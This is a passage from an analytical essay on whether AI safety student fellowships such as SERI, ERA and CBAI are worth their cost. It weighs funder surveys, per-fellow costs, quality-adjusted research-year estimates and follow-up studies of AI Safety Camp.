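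When the fellowship began in June 2025, Fang had already earned a doctorate at Columbia's centre for theoretical neuroscience, interned at Apple, spoken at ICLR and taken a postdoctoral post at Harvard. Somebody with that record could have found a job in AI without CBAI's help. The fellowship may have steered Fang towards safety, and working with Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, presumably helped. But Fang's job at Goodfire is to apply these methods to scientific models, which may be valuable without having much to do with existential risk.

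The job advertisement for research managers says "your success is measured by fellows' accomplishments", such as papers and jobs at top labs. Because the managers also help choose the fellows, they have a good reason to admit people like Fang, who will do well anyway, and less reason to take a chance on someone the programme might change more.

About half of the first cohort received funding to continue for one to four months. This is probably good for the research, but it also means that CBAI was funding some of the fellows who were still working on AI safety that autumn.

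CBAI planned to double the cohort in 2026 and to run fellowships in spring, summer and autumn. The spring round offered up to 15 places and was due to end in April. No results from the 2026 fellows seem to be public yet.

### One career, several programmes

Several people appear in more than one of these records. Marks, who supervised the paper on coded reasoning, had organised the introductory course at Harvard and MIT in 2022. When the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative announced its creation that December, it named its founders as Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. Kuhan is Kuhan Jeyapragasan, evidently the "kuhanj" who had earlier written about running SERI's programmes.

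Two of the other founders may be ERA alumni. The contact address in the Harvard and MIT groups' update suggests that Xander's surname is Davies, and ERA lists an Alexander Davies at the UK AI Security Institute, who is probably the same person. ERA also lists an Alexandra Bates at Constellation, but only the first name matches a founder's. If both matches are correct, ERA can count two of CBAI's founders among its successes, and the Harvard group can also count at least one of them.

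Severin Field surveyed AI experts during ERA's summer fellowship, which funded the work, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field later completed MATS and appears among the *2026 AI Policy Fellows* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). ERA, MATS and IAPS could each correctly list Field as an alum.

Jake Charnock has been a fellow at MATS and ERA and is now a research manager at ERA. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists a former strategy director of MAIA, the MIT group. Among ERA's summer 2026 fellows, Jazon Szabo had already completed MATS, and Nicholas Grabar had been a teaching assistant on CAMBRIA, which Grantable lists as a CBAI programme.

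Adding up the programmes' alumni therefore counts some people more than once. Removing duplicate names would fix the headcount, but estimates of counterfactual impact can still count the same career twice. Suppose that someone needed both ERA and MATS to end up in AI policy, and would have gone into software work if they had missed either one. The organisers of each programme can then correctly say that the career would not have happened without them. A funder of both programmes that adds these claims together will count two careers instead of one.

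## Whether student fellowships are worth their cost

Open Philanthropy has mostly judged programmes like these by asking people who had done well how they got there. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed 217 people, most of them involved in or interested in work on the long-run future. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they credited university groups with 65–75% of the benefit they had received from all effective altruism groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for 40–55%. Rose also suspected there was room for much more at MIT and Princeton. A little over two years later, Open Philanthropy was funding programmes at Stanford, Cambridge, Harvard and MIT.

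The survey is poor evidence about paid fellowships, though. Rose thought most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, before any of the three fellowships existed. Open Philanthropy invited respondents mostly because it or its advisers expected them to do well, so the survey largely missed people who had tried this work and left. It also published only the ten highest scores on each measure, because it worried that readers would think too badly of the rest.

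Open Philanthropy still became more confident in its grants. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, Claire Zabel (2022) reported that the team's spending had risen from about $17 million in 2019 to $60 million in 2021, and that it now spent less time evaluating opportunities and more time creating them. Its research suggested that past grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. Staff time had also become scarcer than money, and a fifth evaluation of the same grantee teaches much less than the first. Zabel listed among the team's mistakes that it had asked grantees for too much information for too long.

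That helps to explain why the funder published so little about results, which is sensible if nearly every grant is good enough to fund. But Zabel also thought the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. Given that difference, knowing where SERI and CERI ranked would have been useful, even if both deserved some money.

### Higher standards and a second survey

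Open Philanthropy soon raised its standard for funding. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, cited the fall in Meta's share price and the growing number of projects that wanted money. Open Philanthropy estimated that about 55% (range 40% to 70%) of its grantmaking for the long-run future over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard, and said the rest were not necessarily bad grants. Those 18 months include the 2022 grants for SERI's and CERI's summers, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether these would have met it. ERA and CBAI both received money afterwards, so they presumably did meet the new standard. SERI has no dated grant after June 2022.

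A second survey, in 2023, reached 329 people. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reported that 60% of them listed something the funder's capacity-building team had supported as one of the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 2% (six people) named SERI MATS. None of the three fellowships is on Bergal's list, which includes influences with as few as five mentions. The survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when SERI's and CERI's fellowships were new and CBAI's did not exist, so their absence is only weak evidence against them. Bergal warned that respondents came partly from organisations the team funded, and might have had those organisations in mind because the funder was asking.

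The result is more encouraging for CBAI's spending on student groups than for any of the fellowships. Bergal also asked nine people doing work she admired what had influenced them, and three of them credited the AI safety community at Harvard. One, Gabriel Wu, now works on alignment at OpenAI and recalled that students in the Harvard group kept pushing people like Wu to apply for things. The only one of the nine to mention any of the three fellowships was Catherine Brewer, the CERI alum who now works for the funder, and Brewer had found a later fellowship at GovAI more helpful. (Bergal chose the nine and said the choice was to some extent cherry-picked.)

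Open Philanthropy has since changed how it supports student groups, but not its opinion of them. Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that it would end new stipends for undergraduates who organise groups. Surveys of organisers had found that stipends made them work more, but also that other students tended to disapprove. Habryka, a frequent critic of the funder, objected that giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. Another reader replied that paid organisers might well do more work, but that nobody had shown they were worth the extra cost. Open Philanthropy later passed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation, and again said it thought the groups were extremely valuable.

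The funder appears to have published no verdict on the fellowships at SERI, ERA or CBAI, perhaps partly because they are a small part of its work. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the grants to ERA and CBAI for that year were less than 2% of that total.

### The price of an added career

Open Philanthropy has not published a cost per fellow, but its grant amounts allow a rough estimate. It paid about $12,100 per fellow at SERI in 2022 ($400,000 for 33 people) and $21,200 at CERI ($509,543 for 24). At CBAI in 2025 it paid at least $23,300, since $350,000 covered up to 15 fellows. Stipends make up about 60% of the SERI figure but only a third of CERI's. Most of the difference presumably went on staff and housing people in a Cambridge college.

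An added career costs more than a place. If the 0.8 chance of a lasting career that fellows gave in the 2022 survey was also their chance without the programme, the programme could add at most 0.2 per fellow, and each added career at CERI cost at least $106,000. Smaller effects make it dearer:

| Added chance per fellow | SERI, 2022 | CERI, 2022 | CBAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $61,000 | $106,000 | $117,000 |
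| 0.10 | $121,000 | $212,000 | $233,000 |
| 0.05 | $242,000 | $425,000 | $467,000 |

Nobody has published a starting chance for CBAI's fellows, so the last column simply borrows the same range.

The minimum cost per career could be lower than $106,000, because fellows gave the 0.8 after receiving an offer and may have been too sure of their plans. If the true chance without CERI was 0.5, the programme could have added up to 0.5 per fellow, which would lower the minimum to about $42,000 per career.

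The calculation also leaves out money from other funders and the value of mentors' time, both of which would raise the cost. CERI may have received an extra $240,000 from Open Philanthropy. If it did, and spent it all on the 2022 summer, the cost per fellow was about $31,000.

The most important benefit missing is probably speed, because a fellowship can help people start sooner even if they were always going to do this work. Brewer told Bergal that having people around at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had brought things forward by perhaps six months, and had then led to the CERI fellowship. Suppose a fellowship also saves six months for the 80% of fellows who would have done this work anyway. That averages 0.4 extra years of work per fellow, so CERI would have bought each extra year for about $53,000, even if it added no new careers. The six months is a guess, but a fairly modest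 one, and on these numbers the case for the fellowship depends more on speed than on changing anybody's mind. Fellows might also end up with better careers rather than earlier ones, but nobody has tried to estimate the value of that.

### Research years per million dollars

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, tried to combine speed, ability and choice of topic in a single number. Its *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with inputs designed to trick them.

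For each participant the Center calculates:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence weights the chance of getting each kind of research job, counting a scientist as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. The time discount makes research worth 20% less for each year of delay. The Center does the calculation with and without the programme, then divides the difference by the cost.

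Its simplest example is a programme with ten undergraduates and a budget of $200,000. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and would work for 58 years after graduating. The programme moves their research from an irrelevant topic to adversarial robustness. With no discounting, it produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 in total, which is 58 per $1 million.

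The full calculation gave these results, with the workshop figures coming from a companion post by the Center for AI Safety:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop for professionals at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
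| Paying one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Paying one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The student group in the Center's estimate is a composite of real ones, and the Center listed HAIST, MAIA and a third group, SAIA, as similar. The estimate is therefore directly relevant to the groups that took about two-thirds of CBAI's grants. But the Center didn't use their attendance or career records, and most of its inputs were second-hand guesses that staff adjusted for consistency.

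The Center did not model a summer fellowship with a mentor. The closest program it modeled was undergraduate stipends, and its intermediate results imply that $50,000 paid for about 24 students, or roughly $2,100 each. A CERI fellow cost ten times as much. If a summer in Cambridge helped each fellow only as much as a stipend, CERI would have produced about 33 QARYs per $1 million, roughly the same as paying PhD students directly. A residential fellowship should do more than a stipend, but ten times more seems doubtful.

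The choice of unit also puts CERI at a disadvantage. The Center counted only technical AI safety research, so a fellow who went on to work on pandemics or advise a government would count for nothing.

The Center's readers mostly argued about how able it had assumed scientists to be. One asked how funding one scientist for a year could produce 84 QARYs. The answer was that the Center had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 QARYs before discounts. Another reader then looked through the published code, found every ability setting at 1, and asked where the tenfold figure came from, but no reply appears below the question.

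The Center assumed that students had roughly average ability, but its estimate for direct funding assumed an above-average scientist. With an average scientist, that estimate would fall from 170 to about 17 per $1 million, and the student group would look eight times better than direct funding instead of slightly worse. The choice of topic matters even more, since the Center acknowledged that two plausible views of which research is relevant could change the final answer by a factor of a thousand. The results are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but they wouldn't be a good basis for choosing between two fellowships.

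### Following people up at AI Safety Camp

The consultancy Arb Research studied AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams spend a few weeks on a project with a research lead. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before, excluding work from the camp itself. After removing those who already had research experience in AI or related fields, they counted eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

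From this they estimated that 5–10% of participants became safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. The camp had about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, so each new researcher cost between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. At the same conversion rate, a CERI fellowship would cost $212,000 to $425,000 per new researcher. The difference comes entirely from the cost per place, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp.

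The estimate is probably generous. The assessment had no comparison group, and someone who publishes once has not necessarily begun a career. The camp's organisers paid $10,000 for the assessment, and Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently. Holton and Yagudin also surveyed past participants, and 4 of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for only those 4 of the 249 participants, the rate is 1.6%, and a new researcher costs between $37,500 and $187,500.

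Holton first converted the camp's results to 333 QARYs per $1 million. Joel Becker, a reader, pointed out that this ignored the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount and its low weight for engineers. Holton cut the figure to about 75, and said that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that. Assumptions about discounting, weighting and delay can therefore change the estimate by a factor of nine, even when the evidence about the camp and the unit are the same.

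The camp's price was low, but Rose later wrote that Open Philanthropy, which funded the three fellowships, had evaluated the camp and decided not to fund it.

Both estimates are now old, and the newer ones are rougher. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) considers BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Of its more than 7,000 students, nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is an assumption, and an evaluation would need to estimate it. Both 80,000 Hours and BlueDot also receive money from Coefficient Giving.

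### Mentors, jobs and time

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, objected that Arb had concentrated on the wrong benefit. MATS mainly tries to speed up people who might enter the field anyway, and Kidd believes that mentorship, not money, is the main limit on producing researchers. On that view, mentors' time is a fellowship's scarcest resource, and a weak fellow uses it poorly even if the stipend is small. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, was less sure. The camp accepts less experienced research leads than MATS does, which lets it take more people, and some of the leads learn as they go. Kidd agreed that such programmes can produce new mentors as well as take up existing mentors' time.

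Funding has become easier to find since that exchange. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. The extra money makes $21,000 for a summer easier to justify, but it doesn't ease the shortage of mentors.

Fellows also need jobs afterwards. 80,000 Hours reported an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other kinds of work. Some jobs attract hundreds of applicants. If a former fellow gets one of them and the next candidate would have been nearly as good, the field gains very little from the "added career" in the table above. But 80,000 Hours says that few applicants have what employers want, and that the gap between the best and the second-best is often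 large. Both can be true, in which case another strong fellow is worth far more than another average one.

CEARCH, a research group that advises donors, argued that effective altruism puts too much into reaching students and young professionals and too little into mid-career people with more expertise. It also thought that community-building might be a poor use of money without cost-effectiveness analyses that outsiders had checked. The first criticism applies less to ERA's recent cohorts, which include former officials and engineers.

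Some people worry that recruits will end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one reader argued that field-building has probably done more harm than good if it is to blame for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone replied that a count of harms that broad must also include equally indirect benefits, such as decades of public concern about the risks. MATS alumni reportedly hold eight safety jobs for every job in AI capabilities. SERI, ERA and CBAI have not published this ratio for their alumni.

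Students take years to become researchers, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects very capable AI soon. Another of Bergal's readers guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never become as good at research as AI systems, and would already put less into the early stages of recruitment. The Center for AI Safety discounts future research by 20% a year. At that rate, one year of research done today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD.

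But some students start much sooner. One reply to Bergal's readers put the delay at under a year in many cases, even for some university students. Adam Kaufman joined a HAIST reading group, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, went through MATS, and took time off from college to work at Redwood. That was quick, but it required the reading group, the retreat and MATS, as well as a willingness to interrupt a degree. The reader who raised the objection accepted that it has less force for policy and communications work.

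A few exceptional people may matter more than all of these averages. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". One alum like that could justify a programme's whole budget, but a small programme might run several good summers without producing one. If one fellow in a hundred were exceptional, a cohort of 24 would have about a 21% chance of including at least one. ERA's nearest equivalent to Hobbhahn may be the two CBAI founders who seem to be among its alumni.
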